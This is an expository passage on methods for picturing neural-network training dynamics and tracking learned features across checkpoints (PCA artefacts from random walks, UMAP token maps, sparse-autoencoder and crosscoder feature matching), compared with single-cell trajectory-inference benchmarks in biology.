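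Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, extended the method to recurrent networks, which read their input one time-step at a time. It draws a point for each unit at each time-step and epoch, and links each unit's points across time-steps and across epochs. The team first tested it on ten simulated units. Over the epochs, six of them went from settling at a fixed point to circling around it, and the other four always settled. The method drew the circling as a single loop with the epochs in order, while PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly showed the circles getting bigger. In another test, two groups followed the same motion, but the team had smoothly distorted the coordinates of one. The method drew them apart, so groups that look separate in its pictures can follow the same dynamics.

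They then trained a 20-unit network to predict the direction of monkeys' reaches from recordings of their brain activity. Within a time-step, the new method kept 62% of each unit's five nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for the next best method and about 26% expected by chance. Between epochs 30 and 50, the units in the picture became less spread out at early time-steps and more spread out at later ones. To check what this meant, the team trained simple classifiers directly on the network's internal states. Over the same epochs, classifiers trained on the later states became steadily better at predicting the direction of the reach, while those trained on the early states improved only briefly. These results support the team's reading of the picture because the classifiers did not use it.

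### A random walk also gives a smooth curve

PCA adds no links between checkpoints, but it can still draw a smooth path from movement that has no direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a walk whose steps are all random:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two random steps are almost at right angles. If every step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance between the positions at steps s and t as |t − s|. The distances depend only on the times, and PCA's picture depends only on the distances, so every such walk produces the same picture. Over n steps, the position on component k is proportional to

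(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The first component is x = cos(πt/n) and the second is y = ½ cos(2πt/n) = x² − ½, so the path is a parabola. The walk starts at one tip, reaches the bottom halfway through and ends at the other tip. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. A researcher could easily read this curve as a network that learns one thing, then switches to learning another in the middle of training.

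Finding most of the variance of a training run in two or three principal components is not evidence that training is confined to a few dimensions. Two components hold 76% of the variance of a random walk in many dimensions, even though nearly every step goes in a new direction. The shared path that Mao and colleagues reported has better support, because different networks followed similar paths, which independent random walks in many dimensions would not do.

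Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained a real image classifier, ResNet-50-v2, which has about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. They recorded every step in three windows of 1,500 steps. PCA plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more of the variance, especially at the end of training, which fits a steady drift in one direction. Plots of the whole run looked like a random walk whose steps shrink over time.

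A PCA plot is therefore a poor way to tell directed from undirected movement, although training does not wander at random, since the loss falls. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, used a more direct measure, the average cosine similarity between the weights at every pair of checkpoints. It was 0.764 for 91 checkpoints of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

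The baseline for that number is 0.374, the similarity between two untrained copies of the network, which were already similar mainly because some weights always start at 1. Measuring directions from the starting weights removes this problem, but then even a random walk's positions lie in similar directions. The cosine between its positions after s and t steps (s < t) is about √(s/t), which averages 2/3 over all pairs. Singh and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with a random walk and found that the networks kept more consistently to one direction.

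Their grid of similarities also contained three clear blocks, with boundaries at epochs 30 and 60. The training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth at those epochs, so the blocks reflect the researchers' choice of schedule rather than a discovery about how networks learn.

A bend in a PCA curve is better evidence of a real change in training if something outside the plot changes at the same time, which would not happen in a random walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to the outputs of transformers trained on regression problems from a fixed set of tasks. With a moderate number of tasks, the path first went towards a method that works on any task, then turned towards a solution specific to the training tasks. The loss on problems from outside the training set fell and then rose.

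### Text tokens as cells

The embryology study by Wang and colleagues used UMAP to draw its maps of tokens from their susceptibilities. For one token and one of the 16 attention heads in the team's 3-million-weight language model, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss from random changes to that head's weights, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the overall loss. Suppose two random changes raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and ℓ − L is 0 after the first and 0.4 after the second. The average product is 0.06 and the product of the averages is 0.04, so the covariance is 0.02 and χ is −0.02. The change that did more damage overall was especially bad for this token, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against the token.

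The team computed these lists for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and drew separate maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They nicknamed the long, thin final map the "rainbow serpent" because different types of token form coloured stripes along it. It is long and thin because one principal component accounts for most of the variance, 98.81% at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. A token's position on this component is roughly its average susceptibility over all heads, so the map runs from tokens that most heads help to predict to tokens that most heads make harder to predict.

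Two changes stood out during training:

- The body thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the model's induction heads were forming. Tokens that repeat an earlier pattern moved to one side. In the original 16 dimensions, the second component's share of these tokens' variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.
- A "spacing fin" grew out of the body. It contains spaces and similar tokens that follow a run of other spaces, with longer runs towards its edge. The team had not known of this structure before.

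To check for artefacts, the team varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every map. Changing how tightly UMAP packs the points made little difference. The fin was not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance. It must therefore come mostly from small differences in the remaining 1.6%, which UMAP enlarges because it uses only information about which points are close.

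Small differences can still be real. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens, calculated without UMAP, changed steadily as the number of preceding spaces grew. This is good evidence that the model treats long runs of spaces differently, but weaker evidence for the team's suggestion that the model counts them, because nobody has found the mechanism. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Here it often made single spaces into separate tokens.

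All four seeds ended with a similar body and fin, even though different heads did the same jobs in different seeds. The map can't show that difference, because renumbering the heads leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. Agreement between seeds shows that the same groups of tokens form each time, but not that the networks have the same wiring.

### The dispute among biologists

*Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* recommended UMAP in 2019 for exploring data without a specific question. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive for this purpose. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the combined neighbours that appear in only one list. The distance averaged more than 0.7,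 and at 0.7 a cell keeps only about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

Some distortion is unavoidable. At most three points on a flat page can all be equally far from one another, so no map can correctly show four equally different cell types. Chari and Pachter also illustrated the distortion by training a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The result preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

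Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that the comparison covered only distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve. They measured how often a cell's neighbours on the map belonged to its own type. UMAP and t-SNE scored above 90% on every data set, while the elephant and two-dimensional PCA scored below 62%. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured UMAP and t-SNE, so the team repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

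Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that analysts should not calculate further results from them. They disagree about using the maps to explore data. Lause and colleagues think a map is a good source of hypotheses if researchers then test them in the full data, whereas Chari and Pachter think researchers are likely to pick whichever map fits their expectations.

However, the reply settles less about pictures of training than it seems to. It defends maps that separate types and explicitly leaves the rest of the original paper aside, so it doesn't answer Chari and Pachter's evidence about paths. They showed that UMAP can break a continuous rolled-up sheet into separate islands, and that changing the number of neighbours can change the direction of velocity arrows. The embryology study's grouping of tokens is better supported than a picture meant to show a route.

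Biologists still use two-dimensional maps. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes PCA followed by a neighbour graph and UMAP as still the de facto standard. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that keeps the maps but shows readers how they distort distances.

### Testing a picture of training

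Researchers can test most features of a training picture against a specific alternative:

| Feature | Another possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth arc through the checkpoints | Undirected movement | Plot a simulated random walk with the same step lengths and save times |
| A turn in a PCA curve | The second cosine | Repeat PCA on the first half of the run |
| Unbroken strands in M-PHATE | Each unit's links to itself | Apply M-PHATE to responses that drift at random |
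| A separate island in UMAP | The choice of settings | Vary the settings and measure the gap in the original data |
| Distinct phases | A change in the learning rate | Train again with a different schedule |

The second test works because the PCA plot of a random walk always turns in the middle of whatever stretch the researcher analyses. In a run of 10,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, the turn would be at step 5,000. If PCA covers only the first 5,000 steps, an artificial turn moves to step 2,500. A real change at step 2,000 should stay there in both plots if it is large enough for PCA to pick up.

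## Can a learned feature be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

Unlike a hidden unit, a learned feature has only the number that a dictionary gives it. For each token, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations x and computes

f = relu(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + b′

The list f has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Each feature adds its direction, a column of D, to x̂ when it is active. Training favors an accurate x̂ and a sparse f, and neither depends on the order of the features, so the order differs between separately trained autoencoders. To link the features of two checkpoints, researchers can match the features of the two dictionaries after training, start training the second dictionary from the first, or train one dictionary on both checkpoints.

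### Matching by resemblance

To match two lists, a researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints and records how strongly each feature responds to each token. The features' directions are a less reliable guide, because the network's internal coordinates can shift during training. The matching has three steps:

1. Calculate the correlation r(u, v) between the responses of each early feature u and each later feature v.
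2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
3. Discard the pairs below a cutoff.

Early features left without a partner count as deaths, and later ones as births.

The second step is an optimal transport problem. Shift and scale each feature's responses so that they have mean 0 and length 1, and call the result z. The squared distance between two features is then

|z_u − z_v|² = 2 − 2r(u, v)

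so the pairing with the highest total correlation also has the lowest total squared distance. If the two lists are equally long and every feature has the same mass, plain optimal transport always has a solution that sends each feature to a single partner, which is this pairing. Matching therefore infers ancestry from resemblance, as Waddington-OT does, and assumes that features change as little as possible. Biologists can test that assumption with barcodes, but nobody can put an inherited mark on a feature.

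One-to-one matching of features between checkpoints is stricter than Waddington-OT, which lets one cell have several kinds of descendant. If a feature for dogs splits into one for pet dogs and one for working dogs, only one of them can be matched to the original, and the other counts as a new feature.

The best total can also break up the best pair. Suppose two early features, A and B, have these correlations with two later ones:

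| | Later feature X | Later feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Early feature A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Early feature B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.2, so the method chooses that pairing even though A and X are nearly identical. Both of the chosen pairs pass a cutoff of 0.5, so the researcher records that A and B both survived. A more natural reading is that A became X, B disappeared and Y is new.

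If the correlation between A and Y were 0.45, the crossed pairing would still have the higher total, 1.05 to 1.0, but A and Y would fail the cutoff. The researcher would then record that A had died and B had survived as X. They can check for this by listing the pairs in which each feature is the other's best match and counting how many of them the total matching breaks.

### About fifty persistent features

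Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied this method to the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. They trained separate autoencoders for four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They compared responses to 20,000 tokens and set the cutoff at 0.5. They counted a feature as alive if it was active on at least 0.5% of the tokens, and as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

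The team found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. At step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly, 37 of its features and 29 of the larger model's already existed. The team concludes that the first 1% of training largely selects a core set of features, and that the rest of training refines how the network uses them.

The definition of persistence favours early features, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also tried stricter definitions. Requiring five checkpoints left 43 features, 86% of them present by step 1,000, and requiring all six left 37, all present by then. The team presents this as a stronger sign of early commitment, but a feature found at all six checkpoints must be present at the first. The number present by step 1,000 is 37 under every definition,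 so the stricter ones only removed features that appeared later.

Another figure is hard to reconcile with the count of 51. The team ranked the smaller model's 3,198 live features at step 1,000 by how widely they fired, and reports that 43% of the top quarter survived to the end, against 0.6% of the bottom quarter. The survivors from the top quarter alone would number about 340, and all of them would be persistent by the stated definition, so the team must have applied some further condition.

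The cutoff is also loose. At a correlation of 0.5, one feature's responses explain only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so a chain of such matches could join features with little in common. This doesn't seem to have happened here, since the persistent features' responses at step 1,000 already resembled their final ones. However, the team selected these features for stable responses but not for stable directions, which weakens its claim that a feature's function settles before its direction.

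### Births per step and births per comparison

Stecher and colleagues report that the birth rate per step fell about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps and another tenfold afterwards. Dividing by steps can create such a fall when the gaps between checkpoints are unequal. If matching errors produced 100 false births at every comparison, the rate would fall 40-fold, from 0.1 per step over a gap of 1,000 steps to 0.0025 over a gap of 40,000, with no change in the network.

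The team's counts allow a better test. They count a newborn feature once for every sampled token that activates it:

| Steps | Comparisons | Births, 160M (thousands) | Births, 410M (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,288 | 1,414 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 154 | 287 |
| 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 91 | 82 |

If features turned over at a constant rate, a longer gap between checkpoints would show at least as many births as a shorter one, even if some features appeared and disappeared within it without being counted. In the smaller model, the second gap is nine times as long as the first but has about an eighth as many births, so the slowdown is real, although its size is uncertain. A broad feature adds far more to these counts than a narrow one, and the first comparison is with an untrained network, where few features could be expected to match. The study also did not use the ten Pythia checkpoints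 between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show when in that period the features appeared.

### What happens when the features are removed

To test whether persistent features matter, the team removed them all at once from all four layers and measured the rise in loss. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size, one of "roots" that were not persistent and one of "leaves". A root is a feature whose tokens include those of many other features, and a leaf is a feature whose tokens include those of no other feature. The loss is in nats, and a rise of 0.90 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token by a factor of about 2.5.

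| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, 410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap widely. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 would be only about 1.3 standard errors. An interval for the difference would be the right one to report, and it could be narrower because both groups were tested on the same text.

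Results from the larger model are clear evidence that persistent features matter more than either comparison group. Unlike in the smaller model, removing leaves did more damage than removing non-persistent roots. The team's headline 91-fold gap between persistent features and leaves in the smaller model comes from dividing by a number close to zero. In the larger model the ratio is about 2.

Unexpectedly, the damage in the smaller model came mostly from the 19 persistent features that were hardest to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text. Removing only these raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which respond to things like paragraph openings and word endings, raised it by 0.001.

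The team had some success using features' responses at step 1,000 to predict which would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, their model ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. But persistent features are so rare that only 4 of the 37 features the model ranked highest were persistent.

### One number for the whole run

An alternative to matching is to copy the dictionary from step 1,000 and continue training it on activations from step 2,000. Feature 300 then starts out as the old feature 300. But it can drift to a different pattern while keeping its number, so the shared number may not correspond to anything that lasted in the network.

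A crosscoder avoids the sequence of dictionaries by fitting all the checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* gives the equations, here with c for the checkpoint:

f = relu(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The activations of one token at every checkpoint feed into a single list f, and each checkpoint has its own directions D_c. A feature that is missing from a checkpoint should get a direction of almost zero length there. For two checkpoints, the share of a feature that belongs to the second is

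|D₂| / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

With lengths of 0.2 and 0.6 the share is 0.75, so the feature is mostly a late one.

Because f is shared, a feature in this version can't respond to different tokens at different checkpoints. Suppose a pattern responds to "dog" early in training and to both "dog" and "cat" later. The crosscoder can represent this only as an old feature for "dog" plus a new one for "cat" that appears later.

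The sparsity penalty can also split one lasting feature in two. Each feature's penalty is its activation f multiplied by the sum of its direction lengths at the two checkpoints. One feature with a length of 1 at both checkpoints has a penalty of f × (1 + 1). Two features, one with a length of 1 at the first checkpoint only and the other at the second only, have a combined penalty of f × 1 + f × 1. The penalties and reconstructions are the same, but the second description contains a death and a birth. Only the limited number of slots in the dictionary favours the single feature.

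He and colleagues use a version that multiplies f by the length of the direction at each checkpoint and turns the feature off there if the result is below a threshold. A feature can then be active for a token at some checkpoints and inactive at others. However, their penalty more than doubles when a feature is active twice as often, counted over tokens and checkpoints together. With their settings, the penalty is 0.020 for one feature that is strongly active for 1% of tokens at every checkpoint, but 0.015 in total for two such features that each cover half the checkpoints. When there are spare feature slots, the penalty therefore favours features that last for fewer checkpoints.

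### From word pieces to grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* trains crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. It selects checkpoints where the models' grammar or activations changed sharply. The Pythia checkpoints come after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Pythia's accuracy at choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject rose from about 50% at the first checkpoint to over 90% at the third.

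To find the features that matter for this task, the team estimated how much removing each one would reduce the model's preference for the right verb. They then calculated how a feature's total effect was divided among the checkpoints:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
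| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first three rows fit the team's main finding that early features detect particular word pieces and later ones detect grammatical categories, with changes continuing long after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the team found separate features for each language early on and more shared ones later. The last row is odd because the feature's effect disappears and then returns. The team notes that most features with this pattern are hard to interpret.

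As a check, they removed features one at a time and compared the damage at different checkpoints. The effect shares predicted the differences with average rank correlations of about 0.95 in Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the direction lengths. This supports the estimates of each feature's effect, but it can't show that a feature is the same thing at two checkpoints, because that assumption is built into the crosscoder.

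The dates are less certain than the effects, because a feature can influence the output only if the output layer, or readout, uses it. He and colleagues found that early in training the readout lags behind the network's internal state. At step 512 of Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was at chance. They found similar gaps in the 1-billion-weight model. The earliest checkpoint in the table is also step 512, or about 1 billion tokens, so some features with little effect there may already have existed without the readout using them.

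He and colleagues also changed when readout features peaked by training three small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter, one and four times the usual value. The typical readout feature peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively, while the final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the steady shift suggests that part of what looks like a new ability appearing is the readout catching up.

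### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint

All of these results depend on randomly initialized dictionaries. Researchers can measure the effect of the initialization by training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint with different seeds. Since the network is the same, any feature without a counterpart in the other dictionary comes from a difference between the dictionaries.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from separate runs for ten models. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other dictionary. In the five worst-affected models, including Pythia-160M, only 47–63% of all features were shared. But of the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most, an average of 43.5 to 48 had no counterpart in another run.

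The cause is a small number of extremely large activations, which put at least 93% of the variance in these models along a single direction. A top-k autoencoder limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so it can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the dominant direction is (1, 0). One dictionary may have a feature pointing along it. Another may combine (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 0.83, so that the second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, but the cosine between (1, 0) and either of the other two features is 0.6, so the features don't count as shared.

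Removing one member of the pair leaves about (0.5, −0.67), which adds a large error in a direction where the value should be zero. This is why such features look so important when researchers remove them one at a time.

Penalising activation size helps because it favours the single feature. In the example, that feature needs a total activation of 1 and the pair needs 1.67. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's dictionaries raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training, which raised sharing to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, sharing rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. For existing dictionaries, excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking worked nearly as well.

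This matters more for the life-history study than for *Crosscoding Through Time*, whose crosscoders already penalise activation size. Stecher and colleagues used top-k autoencoders on Pythia-160M, where Delisle and Tan found that only 9% of the top 50 features recurred. That figure doesn't apply directly to the persistent features, because they were not chosen for importance. But a few barely interpretable features accounted for nearly all the damage from removal, as one would expect if some of them were reconstructing the dominant direction.

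Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds. The number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%, and in the larger model persistent features always did more damage than non-persistent roots. However, a stable count doesn't show that the same features persist across seeds, because two dictionaries could each have about 50 persistent features and share few of them. Matching the 51 features across seeds would show how many are shared.

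Comparing seeds also provides a baseline for feature births and deaths. Suppose each dictionary has 1,000 features, and two dictionaries trained on step 2,000 with different seeds leave 400 unmatched. If the dictionaries for steps 1,000 and 2,000 also leave 400 unmatched, there is no evidence that any feature was born or died. If they leave 550, changes in the network need to explain only the extra 150 or so. The baseline must use the same matching rule as the study, so Delisle and Tan's percentages can't serve as the baseline.

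### Deaths that come from the dictionary

Sometimes a whole layer seems to lose its features. In Pythia-160M's last layer, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 live features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. The layer's largest activations had shrunk about sevenfold, the rest had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer describe the layer. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data produced 38 features instead of 37. The network was still using this layer, so the drop in live features is better evidence of the autoencoder's limits than of what the model forgot.

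Slots that never activate cause smaller errors. In the OLMo crosscoder covering 33 billion and 3,048 billion tokens, 425 of the 16,384 slots were dead, while the crosscoders for the two pairs of earlier checkpoints had none. A rare pattern that loses its slot in one dictionary and regains one in the next will seem to disappear and then return. A strict definition of "alive" also makes features seem to disappear. Under Stecher and colleagues' rule, a feature that responds to 101 of the 20,000 tokens at one checkpoint and 99 at the next no longer counts as alive.

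He and colleagues found the clearest case of a false death. In their main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of features were strong early in training and then faded. When they fitted a second dictionary to the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%. Leaving early checkpoints out of the measurement doesn't explain the drop, because the main dictionary's share was still 25.4% when measured only from step 256 onwards. The same weights can therefore be described with a quarter of the features fading or with almost none. Refitting with a different set of checkpoints takes little compute and shows which deaths depend on that choice.

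Another possible check, like the one for Waddington-OT, is to leave some checkpoints out of training. He and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia-160M reconstructed eight omitted checkpoints nearly as well as those it was trained on. The omitted checkpoints were all from step 10,000 or later, so the test doesn't cover early training, when most feature births and deaths occur.

Their main finding passed more demanding checks. Six measures of change in the readout, such as how far the features' directions rotate, together peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 in all three Pythia models. The peak fell in that window for 20 of 21 dictionaries with different widths, sparsity settings and seeds, and in an adjacent window for the other. The raw weights, measured without a dictionary, moved fastest just before that window. In OLMo-2-7B, the corresponding peak was not statistically significant (p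 = 0.12). Agreement between dictionaries can't show that a method finds the right features. Testing that requires a model whose features are known in advance.

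## How are the methods tested where the answer is known?

To measure how often a method is right, researchers need cases where they already know what happened. They use well-studied tissues, simulated cells and networks simple enough to solve on paper.

### Forty-five programs and 339 data sets

By 2019 biologists had more than 70 programs for inferring trajectories, and these often gave contradictory results on the same cells. Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019) therefore tested programs on a common collection of data sets in *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*. The test covered 45 programs, according to *Single‐Cell RNA Sequencing for Precision Oncology*, and used 110 real and 229 synthetic data sets, according to *scGRN-Entropy*, which reuses some of them.

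Smolander, Junttila and Elo (2023), in *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data*, reran the test on the 216 data sets with tree-shaped trajectories. They describe four accuracy scores, each from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it compares in the true and inferred trajectories |
|---|---|
| Order | The distances between pairs of cells, measured along the trajectory |
| Branches | Which cells belong to which branch |
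| Shape | The network of branches, ignoring the cells |
| Genes | Which genes matter most for the trajectory |

The overall score is the geometric mean, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.52.

The shape score alone can mislead, because any two unbranched trajectories get a perfect 1 even if they put the cells in unrelated orders. The order score uses only distances, so a trajectory that runs exactly backwards scores as well as the correct one.

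Saelens and colleagues replaced three of their four accuracy scores between the preprint and the final paper. They also compared the programs' speed, ease of use and stability. To measure stability, they changed the data slightly and ran each program again. Some programs reset the random number generator to the same state on every run, which guarantees the same output for the same input. A small change in the data can still alter their results a great deal.

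### Why no program won on every shape

*Computational Methods for Single-Cell Proteomics* reports that PAGA, SCORPIUS and Slingshot were among the best performers. But *From multitude to singularity* notes that no program was best on every kind of trajectory. Slingshot did better on lines and on forks with several branches, and Monocle 2 did better on more complicated trees.

The main reason is that each program can return only certain shapes. Slingshot fits trees, so it can't return a cycle. A program that allows more shapes can get a simple one wrong in more ways, because noise along a straight path can look like a branch. scShaper always returns a single path. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own program, MGPfact, in *A model-based factorization method for scRNA data unveils bifurcating transcriptional modules*. scShaper assigned cells to branches better than MGPfact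 on linear data and worse on trees.

A program's settings also affect how well it scores. In the rerun by Smolander and colleagues, Slingshot was the best of three programs on the 69 linear data sets, while their own program, Totem, was the best on the 147 branched ones. The benchmark's version of Slingshot chooses the number of clusters automatically, with a criterion that tends to pick too few. With too few clusters, Slingshot usually finds too few forks, which raises its score on linear data but lowers it on branched data. Its results are therefore probably due partly to this criterion, and an analyst who chose the clusters by hand might get a different ranking.

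The known answers also vary in quality. Of the tree-shaped data sets, 26 are "gold standard" sets, for which biologists know the cell types and the order in which they arise, and 54 are "silver standard". According to *scShaper*, the continuous pseudotimes in the silver sets came from trajectory inference programs that the original researchers had run on the same cells. On those sets the benchmark measures agreement with an earlier program, which favors programs that work in a similar way. The remaining 136 sets are simulated and have exact answers.

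### A benchmark from 2026

The 2019 test did not cover methods that use collection times. *scTimeBench*, published in August 2026, compares ten of them on eight data sets from four species.

One task is to predict a population's gene expression at a time not included in the method's training data. scIMF, which uses a neural network to learn a drift and a noise term, ranked best overall. Squidiff ranked first on one of the four measures of accuracy and last on the other three, so a paper that reported only the first measure could have presented it as the best method.

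Another task is to infer which cell types turn into which, using three human data sets with well-established lineages. The baseline was a simple rule that links each cell type to the type at the next time point with the most correlated expression. Most methods did no better than this rule. The three that use optimal transport, including Waddington-OT and moscot, did best, but their scores were still limited. The overlap between the true and inferred links was low for every method, even though the benchmark used the cutoff that worked best for each one. Choosing that cutoff requires knowing the true links, so a laboratory that doesn't know them would probably do worse.

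The method with the best forecasts was therefore not the best at recovering lineages, although Waddington-OT and moscot could not be included in the forecasting task. The lineages also connect cell types rather than individual cells. Biologists need barcoded clones to connect individual cells.

*Challenges and progress in RNA velocity* tested five velocity methods on three developmental data sets. None scored highly on all of consistency between neighbouring cells, agreement with other methods and robustness to fewer reads. The paper recommends using velocity to generate hypotheses to test in experiments.

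### How a simulator makes cells with a known path

*Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* (Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that simulates cells from the rules of gene regulation. The user starts with groups of genes, called modules, that switch one another on or off. A chain in which each module activates the next gives a linear path. If the last module also represses the first, the path becomes a cycle. Two modules that repress each other give a fork, because only one of them can stay active.

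dyngen then fills the modules with individual genes and turns the network into chemical reactions. A cell can copy a gene, splice the copy, make a protein from it, or break down any of these molecules. Suppose that at some moment a cell copies a gene at an average rate of 4 per hour, and that it holds 4 unspliced and 4 spliced molecules of its RNA. If each unspliced molecule is spliced at a rate of 1 per hour and each spliced one breaks down at a rate of 0.5, the three reactions have rates of 4, 4 and 2. Ignoring proteins, the next reaction comes after six minutes on average, and it is a new copy with probability 40%, a splicing event with probability 40% and a breakdown with probability 20%. The program draws a waiting time and a reaction at random, updates the counts, recalculates the rates and repeats.

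Finally, dyngen takes cells from these simulated histories and uses real data sets to estimate how much RNA a sequencing machine would detect. The analyst receives an ordinary table of counts, while the program keeps each cell's true position and the true rate of every reaction.

These records let Cannoodt and colleagues score RNA velocity gene by gene. They ran velocyto and scVelo on 42 simulated data sets. The average arrows matched the true direction of the trajectory fairly well, with three-quarters of the scores above 0.606, where 1 is perfect. The velocities of individual genes matched poorly, with three-quarters of their correlations with the truth below 0.156. Zheng and colleagues also found, using cell-cycle data, that poor estimates can produce a good picture.

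### When the simulator and the method agree in advance

In dyngen, each gene has constant splicing and breakdown rates, as velocyto and scVelo assume. The low gene scores are strong evidence of a problem because the programs did badly even though this assumption held. High scores would have been weaker evidence that the programs work, since real cells can change these rates.

Suppose a program has an even chance of working on real cells. It passes a simulator's test 95% of the time if it works, and 90% of the time even if it doesn't, because the simulator shares the program's assumptions. Passing raises the probability that the program works from 50% to only 51%, and failing lowers it to 33%.

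Developers often test new programs this way. *A dependency-aware deep generative model for inferring RNA velocity from spatial transcriptomics* introduces spaVelo, which uses cells' positions in a tissue, and tests it on 3,000 simulated cells in a fan-shaped tissue. The cells' RNA levels were calculated from the standard splicing equations, with transcription that depends on location. Of the six programs compared, spaVelo drew the best arrows, while scVelo's pointed the wrong way along the edges of the fan. This is good evidence that scVelo can get directions wrong when location affects the kinetics this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real tissue. Guan and colleagues also tested nn-APPEX on simulated landscapes with the downhill drift and constant diffusivity that their program assumes.

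A simulator can't expose errors caused by processes it leaves out. dyngen simulates each cell independently, so cells can't exchange signals, and Cannoodt and colleagues list cell division among the processes that would need a more detailed model. A method that wrongly treats growth as movement could therefore do well on dyngen data and still fail in a growing embryo.

### When the rankings differ

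Ren and colleagues used 100 of the 339 data sets from the 2019 benchmark to choose a setting for MGPfact and tested it on the other 239, of which 171 were synthetic and 68 were real. Across all 239, the program TinGa had the highest mean score, 0.563, and MGPfact came second with 0.534. On the 68 real data sets alone, MGPfact came first.

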